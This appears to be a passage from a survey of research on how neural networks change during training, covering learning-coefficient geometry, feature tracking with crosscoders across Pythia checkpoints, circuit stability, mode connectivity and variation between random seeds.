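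The architecture also matters. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a model multiplies several matrices together to fill in a larger one. It proves that the hypothesis fails when the model is wide relative to its depth and holds when it is deep relative to its width. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* adds that a good theory must also explain why networks don't generalise better than they do. It suggests that the amount of data changes which regions have the most volume, so with a small training set the largest region may belong to a mediocre solution.

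λ describes only how fast the volume shrinks as the loss threshold ε falls, so a low λ doesn't guarantee a large volume. For example, the loss 10⁸w⁴ has a lower λ than w², but at ε = 0.01 the interval of w where the loss stays below ε is about 30 times narrower for 10⁸w⁴ than for w². It is wider only when ε is below 10⁻⁸. So evidence for the volume hypothesis doesn't automatically support explanations based on λ, or vice versa.

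### Training data that helps, then hurts

If training does involve switches between solutions, the effect of a training example should depend on when the network sees it. Lee and colleagues measure the influence of one example on another by whether their losses rise and fall together across sampled weights. Suppose the posterior is moving from an old region to a new one, and the new one has probability q. The switch then contributes

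q(1 − q) × Δᵢ × Δⱼ

to the covariance of the two losses, where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences in each example's loss between the regions. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 halfway through the switch but only 0.01 when q is 0.99. Influence can therefore peak during a transition, especially between examples on which the old and new solutions differ most.

Lee and colleagues first tested this in a linear network that learned the properties of living things. It learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. At first, training on the dog improved predictions about the sparrow, since both are animals. Once the network began to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog made those predictions worse. Retraining without the dog produced a similar pattern, and briefly removing an example did the most damage around when its influence peaked. But the known equations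 of linear networks predict the same reversals without any posterior, so this experiment can't show that training behaves like Bayesian inference.

In Pythia, they found that the influence between repeated patterns in the text began to change at about step 128, grew until about step 30,000 and then declined. Early in training, learning from opening brackets helped with closing brackets and vice versa, but the two later interfered as the models learned to tell them apart. In a small language model trained from scratch, giving repeated patterns more weight just as the induction circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier. Chen and colleagues had found that influential text from other periods also helped, so timing seems to change the size of the effect without limiting it to one period.

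### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by choosing actions and receiving rewards. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions, and its regret is how far its average reward falls short of the best possible average. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a version of the free-energy formula with regret in place of loss. Their main proof assumes that no sequence of actions can earn more than the best policy earns on average, which holds, for example, when actions have predictable results.

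For SGD, the result suggests that training should move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. The researchers tested this with a simulated mouse that had to find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was more often in the top-left corner than in any other square. Training typically went through three phases, with these average estimates of λ across 25 networks:

| Policy | λ |
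|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 |
| Head for the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Head straight for the cheese | 329 |

At each transition, regret dropped sharply and λ rose. During the last phase, λ declined slowly while the policy hardly changed, which suggests that the network came to compute the same behaviour in a simpler way.

Elliott and colleagues chose settings to maximise the number of runs that went through both transitions. Under some other settings, every run skipped the middle phase, and under one, only some did. The path therefore depended on chance as well as on the task. They leave open how closely SGD follows the posterior in their theorem.

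### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet try to control what forms inside a network by changing its training data, which they call patterning. First they measure how a property of the network, such as a head's λ, would respond if one training example counted slightly more. These responses form a matrix χ, so a small change dh in the weighting of the examples changes the properties by

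dμ = χ dh

To produce a desired change dμ, they solve this equation backwards for the smallest dh that achieves it or comes closest.

They tried this on the same kind of two-layer language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. Earlier measurements had linked one pattern in χ to the induction circuit, so they changed the weight of the tokens most involved in that pattern and trained four models at each setting. When these tokens had zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they had two or four times their usual weight, the heads formed sooner and became stronger. Ordinary models typically had one induction head, while those with the fourfold weighting often had three.

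Wang and Murfet set a harder test, in which two algorithms both fit the training data. They trained transformers to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested, but left out of the training set strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A transformer could therefore get every training answer right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Its answers on the excluded strings showed which algorithm it had learned.

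The researchers looked for training strings that would raise λ for one algorithm more than for the other. They added more strings of each kind and trained 100 networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More strings expected to raise λ for nesting | 0.4% |
| More strings expected to raise λ for counting | 49.7% |

The first addition worked as planned. It raised λ for networks that checked the nesting but barely changed it for those that counted, and all 100 new networks learned to count. The second moved the results in the intended direction, but it did so by lowering λ for both algorithms, more for nesting, rather than by raising it for counting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a method based on very small changes.

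These experiments support the theory better than matching stages afterwards does, because the researchers used the measurements to decide what to change. They also suggest that the posterior is somewhat relevant to ordinary training, though a similar intervention might work for reasons unrelated to the posterior.

### A test on a billion-weight model

Most of these studies come from the research organisation Timaeus and its collaborators, and most of the networks are tiny. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested the connection between geometry and mechanism in a much larger network, Pythia-1B, which has a billion weights. It examined all 144 of the model's attention heads and MLPs at 154 checkpoints.

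For comparison with the geometry, they first used interventions to find a circuit of 26 components that predicts which type of closing bracket comes next. Removing the information these components carried about unclosed brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same amount of random information hardly changed it.

At this scale, the usual sampler under standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, which was enough to change the model's predictions. Pulling the weights back toward their original values strongly enough to prevent this produced estimates that reflected only the strength of the pull, not the loss. Lee and colleagues used a similar sampler for their measurements on Pythia, so the same problem may affect them.

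Ji and colleagues therefore stayed within a region where the predictions hardly changed, and calculated how steeply the loss curved there. Between successive checkpoints, changes in a component's total curvature tended to accompany changes in the damage from ablating it, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own ablation damage with the typical damage across the whole model, so most of the apparent match was a trend that the whole model shared.

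A count of constrained directions, which is closer to λ, was more specific to individual components. Changes in the count correlated with changes in ablation damage at 0.47 for components outside the bracket circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a circuit component becomes more important by having a larger effect along directions that are already constrained, which doesn't change the count. Singular learning theory should matter most for the loss's departures from a simple parabola, but these typically changed the count by only about 0.03%.

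At the final checkpoint, a carefully confined estimate of λ ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as ablation (correlation 0.64). For brackets in natural text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit, the correlation was 0.16.

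## Language-model pretraining: features and circuits across checkpoints

Researchers look for features in a language model's activations and follow them from one checkpoint to the next to learn which properties of the text the model has begun to represent. Measures of the loss's geometry can show that part of the network is changing, but they can't identify those properties. Most of the public checkpoints researchers use come from pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text.

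### Why a feature is hard to follow

On the usual view, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things because the network represents more features than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a few directions out of a long list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The directions d₁, d₂, … are the same for every input, while the strengths f₁, f₂, … vary. A penalty during the autoencoder's training keeps most of the strengths at zero. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the passages where its strength is highest.

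When researchers train one autoencoder on an early checkpoint and another on a late one, feature 512 in the first has no connection with feature 512 in the second, because the numbering is arbitrary. Matching features by direction can also fail, because the model may come to represent the same property along a different direction. Biderman and colleagues note that even on a single finished model, autoencoders that start from different random weights can find different features. Still, the project *sparse features through time* matched features between separately trained autoencoders on checkpoints of a Pythia model with 70 million weights.

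One way to keep feature numbers consistent across checkpoints is to start each autoencoder from the weights of the previous one. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, training only the first autoencoder from scratch. Activations usually change little between neighbouring checkpoints, so a feature has a good chance of keeping its number. The later autoencoders also need less than a twentieth as many training steps as the first.

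A crosscoder fits one dictionary of features to several checkpoints at once. For each token, it reads the activations from all the checkpoints and computes a single set of strengths. Each feature then has a separate direction for each checkpoint c:

x(c) ≈ b(c) + f₁d₁(c) + f₂d₂(c) + f₃d₃(c) + …

The penalty applies to a feature's strength multiplied by the length of its direction, so training shrinks the direction almost to zero at any checkpoint where the feature contributes nothing. For example, if a feature's directions have lengths 0.02, 0.03, 0.8 and 1.1 at four successive checkpoints, the feature formed between the second and the third.

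In a chain of autoencoders, a feature can keep its number while its meaning changes, but a crosscoder feature is active on nearly the same tokens at every checkpoint, so a change of meaning has to appear as one feature fading while another grows.

### From single tokens to concepts

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. The crosscoders had up to 98,304 features and were fitted to the middle layer of each model. To test whether a direction's length measures how far a feature has formed, they trained simple classifiers to detect features from each checkpoint's activations. Classifiers made fewer errors when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and errors.

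Most features belonged to one of two groups. Some existed before training began, weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. The others began to form around step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens into training. Most of these were present at over 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, so these features typically lasted for almost all the rest of training.

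Before step 1,000, the models mainly learned unigram and bigram frequencies, and their loss approached the lowest value possible using those frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

Ge and colleagues also measured how much the features share directions. A feature counts as one dimension if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and as half a dimension if one equally strong feature points the same way. The total across all features fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. They think training compressed the original features to make room for new ones.

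Sparse autoencoders can find features even in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to predict which tokens would activate it. In the larger models, these predictions were often about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones.

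A control experiment by Heap and colleagues suggests why. When they gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores fell to nearly chance. In an ordinary untrained network, the word "century" always has the same input vector, and the random layers preserve enough of it for an autoencoder to find a feature that responds to "century", even though training did not produce that feature.

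Trained and random networks did differ in how abstract their features were. Features in later layers of trained networks typically responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer. A plausible label for a feature in an early checkpoint is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned anything. It is better evidence if features come to respond to a wider range of related tokens.

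Xu and colleagues found such a change in a Pythia model with 410 million weights. Most single-token features existed from the start, but features for concepts formed later, often from activity with no obvious pattern. One concept feature came to respond to both "authentication" and "getRole()", which are related in meaning but share no word. Some single-token features kept their meaning throughout training, while others switched to a different token or came to represent a concept.

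More complex features tend to come later, but the link is weak. When Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features, the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time each feature peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In the larger Pythia model, features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features for repeated sequences mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, much later than induction heads usually form. These timings may be compatible, since one general copying head could support many features that each respond to a particular kind of repetition.

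It is less clear whether features form suddenly. Xu and colleagues took the 25 inputs that most strongly activated each feature at the end of training. They then measured how similar the activations for these inputs were to one another at earlier checkpoints, compared with the activations for random inputs. For most features, the similarity rose gradually. Ge and colleagues found that some features appeared abruptly and others took much longer to form.

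The studies each found that features keep changing direction during training. In Ge and colleagues' models, most features pointed in almost unrelated directions before and after step 1,000, then rotated more slowly. Xu and colleagues found that a feature's direction often continued to drift after its meaning had settled. A direction that detects or controls a property at one checkpoint may therefore fail at another, even if the model still represents the property.

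### Changes after accuracy levels off

A model can represent a property without using it, so both crosscoder studies also examined which features affect the model's answers. Ge and colleagues used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb must agree with a noun several words back. Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk". Removing a few tens of features disrupted performance, and keeping only those features recovered it.

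Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, followed the same skill in three model families. For each feature, they estimated the indirect effect (IE), which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if the feature were set to zero. They then compared its size across three checkpoints:

share at checkpoint c = |IE(c)| / (|IE(1)| + |IE(2)| + |IE(3)|)

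A feature with shares of 0, 0 and 1 affects the answers only at the last checkpoint. These are some of the features from a Pythia model with a billion weights:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
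| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level. Many of the features that mattered most at 4 billion tokens still mattered at the end, but others had lost their influence and new ones had gained it, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

BLOOM, a multilingual model, also changed late in training. Bayazit and colleagues counted how many of the ten most important features for verb agreement each pair of languages shared. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then was much higher at 341 billion, although accuracy had hardly changed since 55 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those that Hindi shared detected punctuation or brackets. Some features already served several languages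 at 6 billion tokens, so the later rise in overlap was not a merger of entirely separate grammars.

These results depend on which checkpoints the researchers compared and how they labelled the features. The researchers also estimated the indirect effects from gradients. Such estimates usually agree well with ablations, but a feature's true effect may differ from its estimate.

### The same algorithm in different heads

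If the features behind a stable skill can change, its algorithm might change too. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, examined this in Pythia models, using four simple tasks:

| Task | Example | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
| Pronoun gender | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he |
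| Greater than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | a number above 32 |
| Verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are |

They tested models with up to 12 billion weights and searched for circuits in those with up to 2.8 billion. For each checkpoint, an automated method estimated the importance of every connection between attention heads and MLPs. It then looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when the rest of the network processed an altered input, such as one with the names swapped.

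Models of different sizes learned each task after roughly the same number of tokens. Above a certain size, larger models learned no faster and sometimes more slowly. On the indirect-object task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-weight model.

The relevant heads appeared at about the same time as the abilities. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the indirect-object task. Perhaps larger models learn no faster because these heads take just as long to form in them, but similar timing doesn't prove this. All the models also trained on the same text, which could explain why they developed on a similar schedule.

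Individual heads sometimes changed function during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the main successor head, which predicts the next item in a series such as the days of the week, lost that function as another head took it over. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly the same.

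Tigges and colleagues first worked out the finished circuit for the indirect-object task, to find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. One group of heads detects that John has appeared twice. A second group uses this information to direct the name movers to Mary instead of John. The name movers copy Mary, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

For each step, they then measured how much of the relevant effect came from heads of the expected type. Once the circuit had formed, these shares stayed fairly stable, even when individual heads gained or lost a function. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. The same steps explained much of the behaviour in models with up to 2.8 billion weights, although the details varied. For example, the 160-million-weight model did not use one type of head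 that helps to detect the repeated name in larger models.

This is good evidence that a circuit can persist when its components are replaced. However, the evidence for the algorithm's stability comes from only one task in one model family, and harder tasks allow more possible algorithms. A share of 50% also leaves room for other processes that might change during training.

A change of training objective can disturb circuits more. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared two ordinary language models with versions trained further to fill in hidden words throughout a text. On a number puzzle that requires planning ahead, the most important computation moved from around layer 17 to around layer 5. On the indirect-object task, it stayed at a similar depth, but the two versions of each model shared less than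 a fifth of their most important connections.

### Structure before ability

In the Pythia models, heads and abilities often appeared too close together to tell which came first. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a clearer sequence in BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. During a short period of training, some attention heads began to follow grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its subject. The researchers scored how often attention picked out the grammatically related word.

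The score rose rapidly, then levelled off while the loss continued to fall steeply for a time. Accuracy on a grammar benchmark improved only after the attention structure had formed. Both changes remained abrupt under continuous metrics, so they were not artefacts of the scoring rule.

Barez and colleagues report that suppressing the attention structure delayed the grammatical ability, which supports the idea that the model needed the structure. The order in which the two appeared would not be enough to show this, because a common cause could have affected attention first and grammar later. However, interfering with attention could also slow learning in other ways.

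Factual recall is a second case. To complete "Marie Curie was born in", a model has to bring information about the name to the position where it predicts the next word. Barez and colleagues describe a 2025 study, *How do language models learn facts?*, in which attention circuits for this kind of recall formed during a plateau in the model's knowledge, followed by rapid improvement. The plateau depended on how often different people or things appeared in the training data.

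This may be because stored facts are of little use until attention can retrieve them, much as the parts of an induction circuit are of little use separately. In both cases, the model was changing internally while its performance plateaued, so such structures might serve as early warnings.

### Does a smooth loss hide sudden steps?

The change in BERT was large enough to be visible in the total loss, but most changes are too small to see there. Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed the quantisation model of neural scaling, in which models learn many separate units of ability, starting with those that are useful most often, and each unit may arrive suddenly.

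A simple calculation shows how this could produce a smooth total loss. Suppose the kth skill comes up with a frequency proportional to 1/k², and a model learns each skill suddenly after needing it a fixed number of times. The tenth skill then takes 100 times as long to learn as the first. If learning a skill removes all the loss it was causing, training looks like this:

| Skills learned | Time (first skill = 1) | Avoidable loss left | Fall in that loss from the latest skill |
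|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 61% |
| 10 | 100 | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 1.0% |

The model learns the hundredth skill as suddenly as the first, but that skill lowers the remaining loss by only 1%. Over a long training run, the total loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/√t, so its curve looks smooth.

The Pythia models learned skills on similar schedules. Tigges and colleagues see this as some support for the quantisation model, since each skill was useful equally often in all of the models. But any theory in which the data determines when models learn skills would predict similar schedules, whether or not they learn them suddenly.

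Finding the steps requires breaking up the total loss, which Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) did with a method called POLCA. Barez and colleagues explain that POLCA divides each example's change in loss into contributions from different directions of movement in weight space, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. This can help when one example depends on several skills, because the effects of those skills may lie along different directions.

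The groups corresponded to concepts that the model learned abruptly at particular points in training, although the total loss showed no visible sudden change. The method guarantees that the members of a group improve at similar times, but not that they share a concept.

The loss on individual tokens can also change suddenly. Chang and colleagues (2024; also described by Barez and colleagues) tracked the loss on one million tokens of unseen text through five training runs. For some tokens, the loss rose or fell suddenly at consistent points across the runs.

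So a smooth curve can hide sudden steps. It probably doesn't consist only of such steps, because Xu and colleagues found that most features form gradually. Gradual changes in several components can also combine into a sudden change in ability, as with induction heads.

### What can researchers predict in advance?

Total loss is the easiest quantity to forecast. Developers fit curves to smaller training runs and use those curves to plan larger runs. They can also spot a problem early if a run departs from the forecast. But if the total hides many separate changes, an accurate forecast of it does little to help predict when a particular ability will appear.

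Some researchers have therefore tried to forecast specific behaviours. In a 2023 study of memorisation, Biderman and others asked whether developers could predict, before training a large model, which training sequences it would be able to reproduce. They argued that such a forecast most needs high recall, meaning that it catches most of the sequences the model will memorise. If it misses one, the developer may pay for a full training run and get a model that leaks private text, whereas a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run.

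In one comparison, early checkpoints of a large model predicted its final memorisation better than smaller, fully trained models did. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore learn more about the large model's memorisation by starting to train it than by fully training a smaller model.

Snell and colleagues (2024) tried to forecast when a new ability would emerge as models get larger. Fine-tuning, or further training on a particular task, lets less capable models acquire an ability that would otherwise appear only in stronger ones. The researchers varied the amount of fine-tuning data, measured how far this shifted the point at which the ability emerged, and fitted a curve to the results. Using only the smaller models, they could predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. The method gives no direct information about when the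 ability will appear during a single model's training.

Internal warning signs are further from practical use. Researchers recognised the attention structures in BERT and the factual-recall circuits as precursors only in hindsight, as with most progress measures. Barez and colleagues point out that no one has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition.

A fair test would set the measure and the warning threshold before a new training run begins, and would count false alarms as well as successes. Studies that start from abilities a model did acquire can't show how often the same internal change occurs without a new ability following.

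Current feature-tracking methods would need some adaptation to give warnings during a training run. A crosscoder learns from all its checkpoints together, so one trained on the final checkpoint isn't available until the run is over. Xu and colleagues' chain of autoencoders can be trained during the run, but their measure of a feature's progress uses the inputs that activate it most strongly at the end of training.

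## Repeated and forked runs: how much depends on the random seed

Most studies of language-model checkpoints follow only one run of each model. Repeating a run with a new seed usually changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. Forking a run separates these two effects by continuing copies of one checkpoint with different data orders, so any difference between the results must have arisen after the fork.

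### When the outcome becomes settled

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this with image classifiers. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the pictures. They then tested networks on the straight line between the two sets of final weights:

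W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

for 30 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. If the error stays low all the way along, the two networks have linear mode connectivity, which means that they lie in the same low-error region. Otherwise there is a barrier, and its height is the highest error on the line minus the average error at the two ends. Frankle and colleagues counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

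When they forked at step 0, so that the copies shared only their initial weights, the error between most pairs rose to the level of random guessing. The exception was LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. The other networks became stable later:

| Network | Dataset | Fork from which there was no barrier | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
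| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

After these points, the data order still affects the exact weights but no longer determines which low-error region the network ends up in. If SGD moves a network at random between regions, as some theories propose, it apparently does so only early in training.

Copies that fork later have less time to drift apart, but this doesn't seem to explain the result. When Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule at the fork and gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length run from there, the barriers were almost the same height as before.

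When a network becomes stable depends on the measure, at least for the ImageNet networks. The table uses test error. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the forks tested.

The same test helps to explain when a lottery ticket, a small part of a network, can train well alone. Frankle and colleagues trained networks, removed the smallest weights, and reset the rest to their values at an earlier step. When very few weights remained, these sparse networks reached full accuracy only if their forked copies had no barrier between them. Sparse versions of ResNet-50 met this condition when reset to epoch 5 or later, much earlier than the full network did. A subnetwork that can train well alone may therefore exist early in training even if it did not exist at the start.

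### Matching the neurons of independent runs

A forked experiment can't show whether runs with different initial weights reach the same region. Interpolating linearly between the weights of such runs isn't a fair test either, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary.

Suppose a network takes one input x and adds the outputs of two ReLU neurons, whose input weights are 1 and −1. One neuron handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones, so the network computes |x|. A second network has the same neurons in the opposite order and computes the same function. Averaging the two networks' weights makes both input weights 0, so the output is 0 for every x. This barrier between the networks disappears if the second network's neurons are first swapped, which doesn't change its function.

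A network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such orderings. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents three ways to search for one that lines up two independently trained networks. The first pairs neurons that respond alike to the same inputs. The second pairs neurons with similar weights, one layer at a time, and repeats until nothing changes. This second method takes seconds to minutes and needs no data. The third trains the ordering to lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks' weights, which works best but takes much more computation.

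On MNIST, all three removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for ResNets much wider than usual, but not for those of ordinary width. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%. The methods also failed early in training, although Ainsworth and colleagues mention a study by Benzing and others in which an ordering found at the end of training connected the networks even at initialisation.

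These results support a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most solutions SGD finds lie in a single low-loss region once their neurons are suitably reordered. The failures don't refute it, since a search through so many orderings can easily miss a good one. But Ainsworth and colleagues constructed solutions by hand that no reordering could connect, so the conjecture can't extend to every possible solution, and the success of matching depends on which solutions training tends to find.

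Connecting networks in pairs also does not show that many networks share one low-loss region. For larger groups, *Git Re-Basin* matches each network to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) argues that this average may itself have a high loss, and merges networks two at a time instead.

Reordering neurons may matter for forked runs too. The copies start with their neurons in the same order, but after an early fork, the same function could end up in different neurons in each copy. Frankle and colleagues did not reorder the neurons, so some of the barriers they found after early forks may separate networks that compute much the same thing.

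### What a barrier implies about mechanism

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) defines two networks as having the same mechanism if they ignore the same changes to the input. This is broader than sharing a circuit, since two different circuits could ignore the same changes. The paper conjectures that if a loss barrier remains between two networks after the best possible reordering of their neurons, they must have different mechanisms.

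To test this, they added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, and the box's position gave away the class. Networks trained with the boxes relied on them, and networks trained without them relied on the pictures. A barrier still separated the two kinds after matching, although the researchers could easily find a curved low-loss path between them. So a low-loss path between two networks is not evidence that they share a mechanism.

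They then trained the box-reliant networks further on pictures without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, a network usually stayed linearly connected to its earlier version and kept using the box whenever a picture had one. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two versions and the network no longer relied on the box. The researchers also proved the conjecture for a simplified task and a network with one hidden layer.

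Two models can compute different functions even when there is no loss barrier between them. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and the right answer is their common value. One linear model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂. Interpolating between their weights gives a model that outputs αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, which is also right on the training data, so there is no barrier. But the two original models disagree whenever x₁ and x₂ differ.

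A barrier that remains after matching is also ambiguous, because the conjecture is about the best possible ordering, and researchers have only the best one they found. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider ImageNet networks would have smaller barriers. If so, the barrier that remained on ImageNet may not come from a difference in mechanism. The test is most useful when researchers also test the networks on altered inputs, which can show directly what each network relies on.

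### Ten runs of each language model

The main set of repeated runs for language models is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It adds 45 runs to the original Pythia models, nine at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), which makes ten per size with the originals. Each added run has a new seed, which changes both the initial weights and the data order. Each also has 154 checkpoints, for a total of about 7,000.

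Most runs went through similar stages. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed near chance until about step 1,000, then began to rise. From about the same step, simple classifiers trained on the models' activations got better at identifying parts of speech, sentence structure and names, and their scores had mostly levelled off by step 10,000. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to make words agree in gender and developed a strong preference for male words such as "he".

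Individual answers varied more. The researchers compared each run's answers with those of the original run, using Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On two science question sets, κ peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If two runs choose each of four options equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of questions. van der Wal and colleagues suspect that κ peaked early because all the runs at first favoured the same wrong answers.

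Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, were clear outliers. Their loss spiked and their accuracy dropped suddenly. To see how they differed internally, the researchers summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their overall size and spread, then fitted a statistical model that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The outliers departed from this order long before their accuracy dropped. They entered the third state early, skipped the fourth and later fell back to an earlier one.

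These states can't yet be used to warn of a poor run. Across ten runs of the 410-million-weight model, the number of checkpoints spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variation in final accuracy, but a close fit is easy to get with so few runs, two of which had far lower accuracy than the rest. For the four smaller model sizes, the figure ranged from 3% to 75%. Reliable predictions also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

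### Predictions that converge, diverge and reconverge

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs at each size and found a less steady pattern. For 4,662 positions in unseen text, they compared the probabilities that two runs gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

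KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) × ln[p(token) / q(token)]

This is zero if the two runs give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. It went through four phases:

| Steps | Difference between runs | What the models were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | barely changed | giving all tokens similar probabilities |
| 16–256 | fell sharply | learning overall word frequencies |
| 256–2,000 | rose sharply | starting to use context |
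| from 2,000 | fell slowly in larger models | using longer contexts better |

The runs reconverged faster in larger models. In the smallest models, they never reconverged and finished training about as far apart as they had started.

The loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the runs were getting closer to the text's true probabilities while moving away from one another. Suppose two of four tokens are each right half the time, and the other two never occur:

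| | Early, both runs | Later, run A | Later, run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct token | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Second correct token | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Each wrong token | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average loss | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Both runs have improved, but the divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.63.

At the end of training, the runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were further apart than before training.

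It is less clear why reconvergence begins when it does. Fehlauer and colleagues note that induction heads form at about the same time and suggest that these may stabilise training. They also acknowledge that the learning-rate schedule could have affected the pattern. The learning rate also peaks at about this time, around step 2,000, and then declines, and smaller steps might help runs to reconverge. Making induction heads form earlier or later under the same schedule would help to separate the two explanations.

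### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

van der Wal and colleagues call training "largely stable", mainly because average scores and the timing of stages were similar. Averages can match even if individual answers don't. Two runs that each get 60% of questions right may succeed on exactly the same questions, or have as few as 20% in common. Their κ of about 0.5 already showed considerable disagreement beneath the similar scores.

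KL divergence also picks up differences that comparing answers or measuring correlation would miss. Fehlauer and colleagues give the example of two models that both rank words by frequency, with one more confident than the other. Their predictions can correlate almost perfectly while the KL divergence is well above zero. Fehlauer and colleagues also give an example of the opposite case, untrained models, which all give nearly equal probabilities to every token. The KL divergence between these models is small, but their predictions don't correlate because the tiny differences within each model's probabilities are random.

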